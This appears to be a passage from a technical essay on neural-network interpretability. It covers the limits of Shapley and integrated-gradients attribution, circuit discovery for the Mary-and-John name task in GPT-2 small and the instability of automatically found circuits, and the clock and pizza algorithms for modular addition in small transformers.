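The tie occurs because the Shapley value divides the effect of any combination of inputs equally among its members, as *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) explains. John Harsanyi proved this in 1963. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) gives a version of the formula with separate terms for AND patterns and OR patterns, both of which are split equally among their inputs. The score keeps only the sum of the two terms. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives the example f = x₁ + 2x₂x₃, with three independent inputs that each average zero. When all three equal 1, they get equal scores,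 although changing x₂ or x₃ has twice the effect of changing x₁.

A defender of attribution has two good replies. The first is to choose a baseline that suits the question. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) works through the AND case with a baseline of (1, 0), a horse without a tag, where integrated gradients gives (0, 1). The same calculation for OR gives (0, 0), so the scores now differ as they should. But this baseline helps only with the question about the tag, and we had to know that question before we could choose the baseline.

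The other reply is to score combinations of inputs as well as single inputs. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) acknowledges that individual Shapley values can't show whether inputs reinforce or duplicate each other, and describes an extension, n-Shapley values, that adds scores for groups of up to n inputs. The pair's score is +1 under AND and −1 under OR. Scores for groups of every size are enough to reconstruct the model's outputs exactly for every mixture of actual and baseline values, but the number of groups doubles with each added input and exceeds a million at 20 inputs.

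Even that full list would describe only which outputs go with which inputs. Suppose one network has a part that computes xy and subtracts this from x + y. Another has a part that computes (1 − x)(1 − y), which is 1 when neither a horse nor a tag is present, and subtracts this from 1. Both networks compute OR, so they give the same output for every input. But if we show each an empty field and ablate that part by setting it to zero, the first network still outputs 0, while the second outputs 1, meaning "horse". Integrated gradients cannot distinguish these networks because Sundararajan and colleagues require that networks with identical outputs get identical scores, so that accidents of training don't affect the explanation. They acknowledge that their method does not address the logic a network uses.

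### Maps of scrambled networks

In the 2010s, researchers often judged saliency maps by eye. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on the networks. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, starting at the output end and working back towards the pixels. If a map shows what a network has learned, it should change when the learned weights are replaced. Plain gradient maps did change, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients as it works back to the pixels, stayed almost the same however much of the network the researchers randomized. These maps also looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in any picture without using a trained network.

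In the integrated gradients map, the shape of a bird was still visible after the researchers randomised the weights in several blocks of layers, but the pattern of positive and negative scores broke up almost as soon as the randomisation began. In another test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten zero.

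These results made many people suspicious of saliency maps, but later work weakened the case for using the results to rank methods. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) pointed out that if a picture contains a single object, even an untrained network may respond mainly to that object, so a correct map would look the same for the trained and untrained networks. They built pictures of two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, in which only one determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed the check on these pictures, highlighting the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the untrained one.

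Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that pure noise scores very well on the test, since random maps never resemble each other. They also found that scrambling the upper layers leaves some of a network's computation in place, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. Researchers still use the test as a minimum requirement, as *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) does for a newer type of classifier. That seems about right, because passing the test shows very little about a method, but a method whose maps never change on any task can't be describing what the network learned.

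### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved something much more general than the AND and OR example. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, which includes SHAP and integrated gradients. (Linear means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's score depends only on its own function.)

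The theorem concerns a user who sees the scores and has to decide between two ways the model might behave when one input changes by a small amount. Would a higher income raise a loan applicant's chances, for example, or lower them? Call these behaviours A and B. Sensitivity is the probability that the user answers B when B is true, and specificity is the probability that the user answers A when A is true, each measured on the model for which the user's rule does worst. For any rule based on the scores alone,

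specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets ½ for each, so no rule is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The proof assumes that the input can vary continuously around its present value, and that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes being considered. It also assumes that, for any chosen behavior near the input, the models under consideration include one that behaves that way there and is piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this second assumption.

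Two models with a single input illustrate the proof. As the input goes from a baseline of 0 to its actual value of 1, the first model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1. The second's rises from 0 to 2 at the halfway point, then falls to 1. Completeness requires the input's score to be f(1) − f(0), which is 1 for both models. But increasing the input slightly above 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. Bilodeau and colleagues show that one can always change a model's outputs between the baseline and the input to produce any chosen score, without changing how the model behaves near the input.

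People draw the inference that the theorem rules out. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers studying cancer trials who took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results. The criteria may have had no effect, but the scores didn't establish that.

A worst-case theorem doesn't show how well the methods work on ordinary trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested them on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance on almost all of them. Plain gradients and two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on the images. The image test was harsh because it was about single pixels, and people looking at the horse heatmap weren't trying to learn the effect of a single pixel.

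The theorem does not apply to linear models, for which the scores give correct answers, or to plain gradients, which are reliable if the change is small enough. At (1, 1), the gradient is 1 for both inputs under AND and 0 for both under OR, which in this case is exactly how much the output would fall if we removed one of them. But gradients are not complete. Under OR, they suggest that neither the horse nor the tag mattered. The theorem also does not address how to divide the difference between an output and a baseline, which is the question complete methods are designed to answer. An insurer needs such a division to itemise a premium.

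Anyone with access to the model can also change the input and see how the output changes. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that, if the output can't change too steeply, about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a model is sensitive to a ten-pixel watermark, with no false alarms and a better than 90% chance of detection. Lapuschkin and colleagues ran a similar test when they cut out the tag, but they used the heatmap to decide where to cut.

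### Attribution to parts

The formulas don't require the things they score to be inputs. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that researchers who score inputs and researchers who score a network's parts use the same techniques under different names. Covering a patch of an image corresponds to ablating or patching a part. There is a Shapley value for neurons. And attribution patching, a fast way to estimate what activation patching would do, multiplies a difference by a gradient, much as integrated gradients does:

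effect of patching ≈ (a_donor − a_original) · ∂(behaviour score)/∂a

where a is the part's activation and the gradient comes from the original run.

Zhang and colleagues classify ACDC, a program that finds circuits automatically, as a component attribution method. If they are right, a circuit found this way is itself a kind of attribution, with the low-scoring parts and connections removed, and it can go wrong in the same way as other attributions. Suppose either of two attention heads can supply the answer on its own. Ablating one at a time changes nothing, so a search that scored heads this way would discard both, even though the network fails when both are removed. A search using Shapley values would keep both heads, but would give them the same scores as two heads that were both necessary.

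Results from shared methods can still differ in how informative they are. Scores for a network's parts would distinguish the two OR networks, and a circuit also records which part feeds which. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers use gradients for different purposes in different fields, and that sparse autoencoders don't fit their scheme. That exception is important because researchers use sparse autoencoders to find out what activations represent, which no score for a head or a connection shows.

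The same formulas apply to language models, where the inputs are tokens and the baseline can be a vector of zeros. Token scores can miss things that scores for a model's internal components reveal. Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which input scores don't show that a model relies on a sensitive attribute, while component attribution finds neurons that encode a biased pattern. But Joshi and colleagues' caution about refusal applies to circuits too, because a different circuit might have passed the same ablation test.

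Joshi and colleagues also separate the average effect of a change over many prompts from its effect on one prompt. They argue that even if we know exactly what a change would have done on one prompt, we can't extend the result to others without a model of how the variables inside the network affect one another. This limits token scores in particular, since each set describes a single prompt. A researcher can test another word by putting it in and running the model, which takes little compute and is more reliable than inferring the answer from a score. But there are far too many possible prompts to test them all, and for the untested ones she needs some account of what the network's parts do.

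## Naming the right person in GPT-2: a circuit and the signals it carries

GPT-2 small, a transformer with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out which of the model's 144 attention heads produce this answer and what each one does. This was one of the first detailed accounts of how a language model's parts work together. The model is tiny by current standards, but researchers have tested new methods on this task ever since. Some of their results make it doubtful that the task has a single circuit.

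### The circuit of 2022

Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with common first names, places and objects. They scored the model by the difference between the right name's logit and the wrong name's. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities, and the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Across 100,000 sentences, the average difference was 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

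A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that occurs twice and saying the one left. Wang and colleagues claim GPT-2 small does roughly the same. To find the heads involved, they used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what one head sends to a chosen destination while the other heads keep their original outputs. The donor sentences had the same structure but three unrelated names, so no name occurred twice.

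Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 had a large direct effect in favour of the right name. From the last word of the prompt, these heads attend mainly to "Mary", and they raise the logit of whichever name they attend to, so the researchers called them name movers. To find out why the name movers prefer "Mary" to "John", they patched the paths into the name movers' queries and found four heads in layers 7 and 8. Patching all four made the name movers pay more attention to "John". They called these four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John). Patching the paths into the S-inhibition heads' values revealed earlier heads that detect the repeated name.

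The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Attend from | Attend to | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | the word after the first "John" | the first "John" | copy information about "John" onto the next word |
| Duplicate token | 3 | the second "John" | the first "John" | signal that the name is a repeat, and where it came before |
| Induction | 4 | the second "John" | the word after the first "John" | give the same signal, using the previous token heads' work |
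| S-inhibition | 4 | the last word | the second "John" | steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | the last word | "Mary" | raise the name they attend to |
| Negative name mover | 2 | the last word | "Mary" | lower the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | the last word | varies | raise "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues then ablated every head outside the circuit, replacing each head's output with its average over the three-name sentences. This removes information about which name is which but keeps the grammar. The 26 heads in the circuit preserved 87% of the logit difference, but all the MLP blocks were still running. Without any of the MLP blocks after the first, the model could not do the task at all, and the circuit doesn't explain why.

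### Wiring and role labels

Without its last column, the table lists only heads and the paths between them. Someone with only this list could predict that corrupting the path from an S-inhibition head to a name mover would lower the logit difference. But they would have no reason to expect the circuit to fail on one new sentence rather than another, because the list contains nothing about names or repetition.

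The role labels lead to predictions about new inputs. If the name movers copy names, they should do so for names in general, whatever the sentence. Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended entirely to a single name, and checked whether that name was among the five tokens whose logits the head raised most. It was in over 95% of cases for the name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

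The labels also suggest a way to make the model fail. If it finds the answer by looking for the repeated name, it should make more mistakes when both names occur twice. The researchers added a sentence about Mary in the middle of the prompt, such as "Mary had a good day", and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the error rate fell to 0.4%, so the added length didn't cause the errors. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit, but the labels give a reason for trying them that the wiring doesn't.

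Some of the labels are less secure. Induction heads are named for a different job, continuing a sequence by finding an earlier copy of it. Here their output mainly indicates where "John" occurred before, and Wang and colleagues did not work out how. In *S3martCirc*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2027) object that labels such as "name mover" depend on subjective judgement. They propose sorting components by how much each one changes the pattern of similarities between tokens. By this measure, S-inhibition heads pass information along and name movers transform it. The measure works for any task, but a researcher who knew only that a head "transforms" its input could not have predicted the trouble with two Marys.

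Wang and colleagues also went some way beyond labels by asking what the S-inhibition heads send. They built donor sentences that reversed some of the information and kept the rest, and found two signals. One identifies the name to avoid, and the other gives its position. The average logit difference roughly fits the formula

logit difference ≈ 2.31·P + 0.99·T

where P is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it points to the other name. T is 1 for the correct name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. With only the position reversed, the formula gives −1.32 and the measured value was −0.99, so on average the model favoured "John". The position signal therefore matters more than the name, though Wang and colleagues couldn't say what it looked like inside the model.

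### The direction behind the position signal

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found out by studying the model's weights. A head in GPT-2 small can write into only 64 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, so one head affects a later one only if it writes into directions that the later head reads. An existing measure of this overlap, the composition score, multiplies the first head's output matrix W₁ by the matrix W₂ with which the second head reads:

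score = ‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖·‖W₂‖)

The bars stand for the overall size of a matrix. For whole heads, the scores turned out to be mostly noise, and pairs that Wang and colleagues had shown to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. Merullo and colleagues therefore used singular value decomposition, a standard method for splitting a matrix into simple pieces:

W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + s₆₄u₆₄v₆₄ᵀ

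Each piece reads one direction, writes along one direction, and has a strength s. The scores then became much clearer. In one S-inhibition head, a single piece's score for its effect on a name mover was five standard deviations above the head's average. The other S-inhibition heads had a similar dominant piece.

Since each piece writes along a single line, the researchers could replace a head's whole output with a point on that line and then move the point. Moving it to one end made the name mover avoid the first name in the sentence, and moving it to the other end made it avoid the second, regardless of what the names were. Pieces with other functions and randomly chosen heads did not have this effect.

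This answers what-if questions that the circuit alone does not. We can now predict what happens if we write this vector into the model on a sentence about two other people, or reverse its sign. An equally large vector in most other directions should have little effect. The alignment between what one head writes and what another reads also explains why the first can affect the second, much as the path of the kite string explains why a door opens in Cartwright's pencil sharpener.

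A known danger in experiments on single directions is that changing one can alter the output by activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Merullo and colleagues checked for this by swapping only the signals along their lines between pairs of sentences. The swap removed 97.5% of the preference for the right name and made the model choose the other name in 35% of cases. In earlier work by other researchers, a direction that an optimiser had chosen for this purpose did somewhat better, at 111.5% and 45.1%. It is reassuring that directions read from the weights came so close, but the swap still left the answer unchanged in most cases.

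### Why longer lists go wrong

Merullo and colleagues then used the signal to study a task that GPT-2 small does badly. The prompt lists some objects to buy, then gives the order of purchase but leaves out the object bought last: "Today I need a pen, a cup and a pear. First I will buy the pear, then the pen, and then the". (This example is invented, but theirs are similar.) The model gets worse as the list grows, and tends to name the last object on the list whether or not it is correct. The transformer design doesn't explain this, because an attention head can attend to any earlier word equally easily.

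The S-inhibition heads are active on this task too. Moving along one line was no longer enough, because the name mover's attention jumped between the first and last objects and skipped those in between. The researchers therefore combined three of the pieces into a three-dimensional space and recorded which object the name mover attended to at each point on a grid. The space divided into regions, one for each position in the list. As the list grew, the regions became thinner wedges, and from about nine or ten objects they began to break up.

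If the model selects a list item this way, putting the signal in the correct region should improve accuracy. Doing so raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects, and to about 51% with eight, which is what the unmodified model achieves with four.

These figures let us distinguish two possible causes of the failure. The earlier heads might send the wrong signal, or the name mover might be unable to pick out the right object even with the best available signal. With three objects, correcting the signal removes most of the errors, so much of the problem lies in the signal. With eight, about half the answers stay wrong after the correction, which fits the space having become too crowded. The wiring is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from a circuit diagram which explanation applies.

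The experimenters had to know the correct answer to choose the region, so nobody could use this intervention as a practical repair. Almost any intervention that uses the answer might raise accuracy somewhat, so the strongest evidence is that the benefit shrinks as the regions get smaller. Merullo and colleagues don't claim that larger models fail for the same reason. Pythia 6.9B, which is about 50 times larger, does well with up to about ten objects, and they did not examine how.

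The method depended heavily on the circuit, because Wang and colleagues had already found the heads that Merullo and colleagues compared. Merullo and colleagues later recovered most of the circuit from the weights alone, starting from one piece of an S-inhibition head, but the method did not find a clear signal between previous token heads and induction heads. It also doesn't directly apply to models that encode a word's position by rotating queries and keys, as most recent language models do.

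### Heads that replace missing heads

The backup name movers in the table were found by accident. Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed any others. They expected the model to fail, but the logit difference dropped by only 5% because other heads took over. Some of these heads act like weaker name movers even in the intact model, while others attend to both names equally or favour "John". One of the negative name movers, head 7 in layer 10, switched from lowering the right name's logit to raising it.

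This is called self-repair. McGrath and colleagues described similar compensation in 2023 as the "hydra effect". The cause in GPT-2 small is unknown, but Wang and colleagues suspect dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and may make the model less dependent on any single part.

Self-repair makes an ablated head look less important than it was, and it also creates a problem for circuits. A description of the undamaged model could leave out the backup heads, but it would then be wrong about what happens when the name movers are missing.

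Wang and colleagues therefore tested whether their circuit was complete by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the two should perform similarly whichever heads are removed. They did when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes. But when the researchers searched for sets that would make the results differ, they found some for which the logit differences diverged by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original value. With no heads removed, a simpler circuit without backup or negative heads matched the model better than the full circuit did, with a gap of 0.1 compared with 0.46. Choosing circuits by faithfulness alone would have favoured the simpler one, even though it is worse at predicting the effects of removing heads.

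### Many subgraphs for one task

Finding the circuit by hand took a lot of work, and researchers soon wrote programs to find circuits automatically. These programs treat the model as a graph in which heads and MLP blocks are nodes and the connections between them are edges. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges at the usual level of detail. ACDC works backwards from the output and deletes each edge whose removal changes the output by less than a set threshold. Edge attribution patching applies attribution patching to every edge at once and keeps the edges with the highest scores. More recent programs give every edge an adjustable switch, or mask, and train the switches to preserve performance with as few edges as possible.

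Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, tested whether such a program would find the same circuit twice. They trained one mask on the Mary-and-John task, then another with a penalty for reusing the first one's edges. The two subgraphs have 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each gets every test sentence right when all other edges are set to zero, but they share only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges found in either. This overlap is very small, though Chen and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they call it close to chance, since two random subgraphs of these sizes would share about 46 edges.

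The older programs are also unstable. ACDC found different circuits when Chen and colleagues changed the arbitrary order in which it visited the heads within a layer, and edge attribution patching did so when they changed only the names in the sentences. Other researchers had already found several valid circuits for the same behaviour in toy networks, and Chen and colleagues' results extend the problem to a real language model.

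In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The model sees a sequence of unrelated words in which an earlier stretch begins to repeat, as in A B C D … A B C, and has to predict D. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the training data. They used ACDC to extract three circuits per model for each of four frequency bands and a mixed condition, for a total of 75.

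The models do not seem to process rare words in a special way, although the circuits for rare words were larger than those for common words and looked different. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the edges that seemed specific to one band, those edges helped in the other bands too. A core of edges that most bands shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. Swapping internal activations between rare-word and common-word prompts did not disrupt the computation. Even repeated runs on the same band gave different circuits that worked equally well.

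A negative result like this could mean that the tests are too weak to find real differences. To check, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules, copying from the prompt and recalling a memorised answer, and confirmed by ablation that the models used different components for the two rules. The tests detected this difference, but they could still have missed very small advantages in the Pythia models, or differences between the features inside a component.

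Bayat Makou and colleagues also found a flaw in how researchers often score circuits. A program may select only one of a head's outgoing edges, but the test that follows often keeps all of them. They call this source-level evaluation, as opposed to edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the selected edges. Source-level evaluation inflated accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. It also hides differences between circuits by adding the same extra edges to all of them.

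### One mechanism or several

Chen and colleagues think a model has many working mechanisms for a task, all active in normal use. Bayat Makou and colleagues think their circuits are different samples of one mechanism. Both could be right, since the two groups used different tasks and programs, but the same what-if questions help test each claim. If two subgraphs are separate mechanisms, we should be able to disable one and leave the other working, or find inputs on which they give different answers.

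When Chen and colleagues removed the first subgraph from the full model, accuracy fell to 46%, about the level of guessing, even though more than 90% of the second subgraph's edges remained. So the second subgraph can't serve as an independent backup, at least in that setting, and the few edges it shares with the first may account for much of the accuracy. A larger experiment provides more evidence for this. Its 20 subgraphs had only 11 edges in common, but those 11 edges alone reached over 90% accuracy. However, the training procedure explicitly rewarded masks whose removal breaks the task, and removing over a thousand edges may do other kinds of damage.

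Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, found better evidence that models use several mechanisms for different inputs. They wrote variants of the Mary-and-John task, for example with a third person or in the passive voice, and extracted a circuit for each in GPT-2 small and two larger models. For 21 pairs of variants, they then tested each circuit on the other variant's sentences. Both circuits worked on both variants in only three pairs. In 14, only one circuit transferred, and in four neither did. Yet across all the tasks in the study, pairs of circuits that failed to transfer in either direction still shared a median of 45% of their combined edges, compared with 54% for pairs that transferred both ways.

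Overlap is therefore a poor guide to whether two subgraphs are parts of one mechanism, since they might be when they share 4% of their edges and might not be when they share 45%. High faithfulness doesn't show that a circuit is a single mechanism either. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with a task about which object is in which box, and the program returned one circuit that worked about as well on each task as the circuits made for that task alone. Most of its edges came from the two separate circuits. For prompts of the same form, the evidence seems to favour one mechanism that many different subgraphs can partly capture, but changing the form may well bring in other mechanisms.

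A more basic objection to the results from trained masks is that training a mask with 32,500 switches may produce a route that solves the task but that the intact model never uses. Setting the other edges to zero changes the input to every remaining part, and a part may then do something quite different.

The smallest subgraph that Chen and colleagues found has three edges, which run from the input to the first MLP block, from that block to the values of one attention head, and from that head to the output. On its own, this subgraph gets 86.7% of the sentences right. Wang and colleagues had identified the head, number 7 in layer 10, as a negative name mover. In the intact model, it attends mainly to "Mary" and lowers the score of the right answer.

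The role label suggests how this head could produce the right answer in isolation. Its queries and keys receive nothing from the sentence, so it presumably attends to every word equally. A head that lowers the score of every name it attends to would then lower "John" twice and "Mary" once, leaving "Mary" ahead. If so, the route solves the task by counting names, without the S-inhibition signal. This explanation could not have been worked out from the three edges alone. Researchers could test it on sentences where each name occurs twice, since the route should then drop to guessing.

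Some of Chen and colleagues' results are evidence that the route is not just an artefact. In the full model, cutting any one of the three edges barely changes accuracy, but cutting any two lowers it to about 31%, so the intact model must depend on these edges in some way. But losing a helpful route should leave the model guessing, with accuracy near 50%. Accuracy well below that suggests that the cuts make other parts of the model push the output towards the wrong name.

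Chen and colleagues also argue that none of the three edges is indispensable. When they banned all three, the program could no longer find a good subgraph for the whole task, but it could when they split the sentences by the order of the names. But the split makes the task easier. If "Mary" always comes first, a subgraph can succeed by outputting the first name, without detecting that "John" occurs twice.

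The similarity between circuits also depends on the training goal. When Chen and colleagues trained masks only to choose the right name, the least similar pair of circuits shared 6% of their combined edges. When the masks had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, the least similar pair shared 34%. A stricter goal makes it harder for training to invent routes, but it doesn't produce a unique circuit, since two circuits can still differ in most of their edges.

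Chen and colleagues' theorem doesn't remove the objection, because it relies on counting. A large network has so many subgraphs that, under certain assumptions, some very different ones must produce nearly the same outputs. This could be true whether or not the intact model uses any of them. The guarantee also weakens as the test includes more prompts, because the number of possible sets of outputs grows exponentially.

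Researchers can make circuits more stable by running a program many times and keeping the edges that recur, as Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) adds a guarantee by running the program on many random subsets of the examples and keeping only the edges selected consistently. With high confidence, those edges will survive the addition, removal or replacement of a few examples. On three language tasks in GPT-2 small, including this one, the resulting circuits had up to 80% fewer edges at equal or better accuracy. But a program could find a route the model doesn't use every time it runs, so stability doesn't show that the model relies on what the program finds.

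A more direct test would compare the signals. If two subgraphs both steer the name mover with the position signal that Merullo and colleagues found, along the same direction, there is little reason to call them separate mechanisms, even if they share few edges. But the signals could also differ. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe work by Franco and colleagues (2026) in which the same name mover receives different signals on different sentence templates but does the same job.

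## Modular addition in a small transformer: features that show why the circuit works

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. Clock times work this way with a modulus of 12: nine hours after 5 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Small transformers trained on this task with larger moduli are among the best-understood neural networks. In GPT-2 small, researchers first had to find out which of 144 heads mattered. A network for modular addition can have just one layer, with four heads and one MLP block, so listing its parts explains very little, and nearly all of the explanation comes from what those parts represent.

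### Adding angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to do addition modulo 113. The input is two numbers, a and b, followed by an equals sign, and the output is a logit for each of the 113 possible answers.

You can do the sum by hand with angles. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30 degrees, so 5 is at 150 degrees and 9 is at 270. Together they make 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60, and 60 degrees is 2 o'clock. Taking the remainder needs no separate step because angles repeat after a full turn.

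Nanda and colleagues found that their network does much the same. It represents each number as a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/113, and k is a whole number called the frequency. With k = 1, counting from 0 up to 113 goes round the circle once, and with k = 14 it goes round 14 times. Two identities from school trigonometry then give the point for the sum:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

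sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

A third identity compares that point with each candidate answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

The result is 1 if c is correct and less than 1 otherwise. For 5 + 9 on the clock, the correct answer, 2, scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

On a circle of 113 numbers with k = 1, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, which is too close to be safe. The network therefore uses five frequencies at once, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the results:

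logit(c) ≈ Σₖ αₖ·cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

where each αₖ is a positive weight. All five waves peak at the right answer, but elsewhere they are out of step and partly cancel. If the weights were equal, the right answer would score 5 and the next number up would score about −2.

### Evidence from weights, activations and ablations

The first clue was that the network was periodic throughout. Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves, to the matrix that turns numbers into vectors. Only six frequencies had appreciable size, and later parts of the network made significant use of five of them. The matrix that maps the MLP neurons to the logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of those five frequencies, with the remainder making up less than 0.55% of the matrix's size.

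The activations matched the weights. Along each of those ten directions, cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) explained 93% to 98% of the variation in the MLP activations. The formula for the logits, with only five coefficients to fit, explained 95% of the variation in all 1.4 million logits (113 answers for each of 12,769 pairs).

The researchers then removed parts of the network's computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the loss, the measure of error used in training, much higher. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest seems to be noise. This drop is small in absolute terms, because the original loss was only 0.00000024. When the researchers removed the ten directions from the MLP activations, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability. These features pass tests for being both necessary and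 sufficient, which few circuits do.

Knowing the ten directions lets us answer what-if questions that a diagram of the parts leaves open. The diagram shows that the output depends on the MLP block. The formula also lets us predict that rotating the activations at each frequency by the angle that stands for 1 will make the network's answer one too high. Rotating them by angles that match no single number should produce no clear answer.

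### Watching the features form

Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but still failed on new ones. Its accuracy on new pairs rose sharply to almost 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. This delayed jump is called grokking, and judging by accuracy alone, the network seems to learn to add suddenly.

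The researchers tested versions of the network saved during training, measuring how well each performed with only the five frequencies and how well it performed without them. From about 1,400 passes onwards, removing the frequencies increasingly hurt performance on the training pairs, so the network was already coming to rely on them. Accuracy on new pairs jumped much later, as weight decay (a training penalty that shrinks weights) was removing the memorised answers. Without weight decay or something similar, the network never grokked.

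Barez and colleagues describe later work by Varma and colleagues (2023), who explained grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient generalising one. From this they correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned to generalise goes back to memorising when training continues on too few examples. But nobody knows which five frequencies to track for Nanda and colleagues' measurements until training has finished, and even then the measurements don't give a way to predict when the jump will come.

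### Averaging instead of adding

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called the algorithm that adds angles the "clock" and described an alternative. They trained two kinds of transformer on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one in which every head gave all positions the same fixed weight. The fixed-weight heads could add information from the two numbers but not multiply it. The identities for adding angles require multiplication, which an ordinary head can do because its attention weights depend on the input. A network with fixed attention therefore needs another method.

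It averages the two points. On the 12-hour clock, 5 and 9 are at 150 and 270 degrees, and their midpoint is at 210 degrees, halfway between the centre and the rim. Doubling 210 gives 420 degrees, or 60, so the answer is again 2. Zhong and colleagues call this the pizza algorithm because the midpoints are scattered inside the circle like toppings. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the network has to determine which slice a midpoint falls in.

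The averaging has a cost, which follows from two more identities:

½(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2)·cos(w(a + b)/2)

½(sin(wa) + sin(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2)·sin(w(a + b)/2)

The midpoint therefore lies in the direction w(a + b)/2, which is half the angle we want, and its distance from the centre is the size of cos(w(a − b)/2). The MLP block doubles the angle but leaves the distance as it is, so the logits at one frequency are

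logit(c) ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)|·cos(w(a + b − c))

The absolute value bars make the factor positive, because doubling the angle of a midpoint on the opposite side of the centre gives the same angle. Apart from this factor, the formula is the same as the clock's.

For 5 and 9, which are 120 degrees apart, the factor is cos(60°), or one half, so the right answer leads its neighbours by 0.07 instead of 0.13. If the numbers are six hours apart, the factor is cos(90°), which is zero. For example, 1 and 7 add to 8, and 2 and 8 add to 10, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre of the clock, so the network cannot tell them apart at this frequency.

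With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle, but some come close. On the fixed-attention network's frequency-17 circle, the formula gives a factor of only 0.03 for numbers that differ by 26, while numbers that differ by 7 get almost the full signal. On the network's other two main circles, with frequencies 3 and 44, a difference of 26 gives factors of 0.53 and 0.34. This is a good reason to use several circles, since a pair that gets a weak signal on one can get a stronger signal on another.

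A component diagram would be nearly the same for both networks: embeddings, four heads, one MLP block, output. It might include a note that one network's attention is fixed, but nobody could derive the number 26 from that note. Describing the embeddings would not be enough either, since both networks put their numbers on circles. To predict which inputs have a weak signal, we need to know what the network does with the two points.

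### Tests that tell them apart

Zhong and colleagues tested the prediction by altering the embeddings to leave only one circle. The fixed-attention network then got 32.8% of the sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. The ordinary-attention network's accuracy did not depend on a − b. On each isolated circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's logits, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

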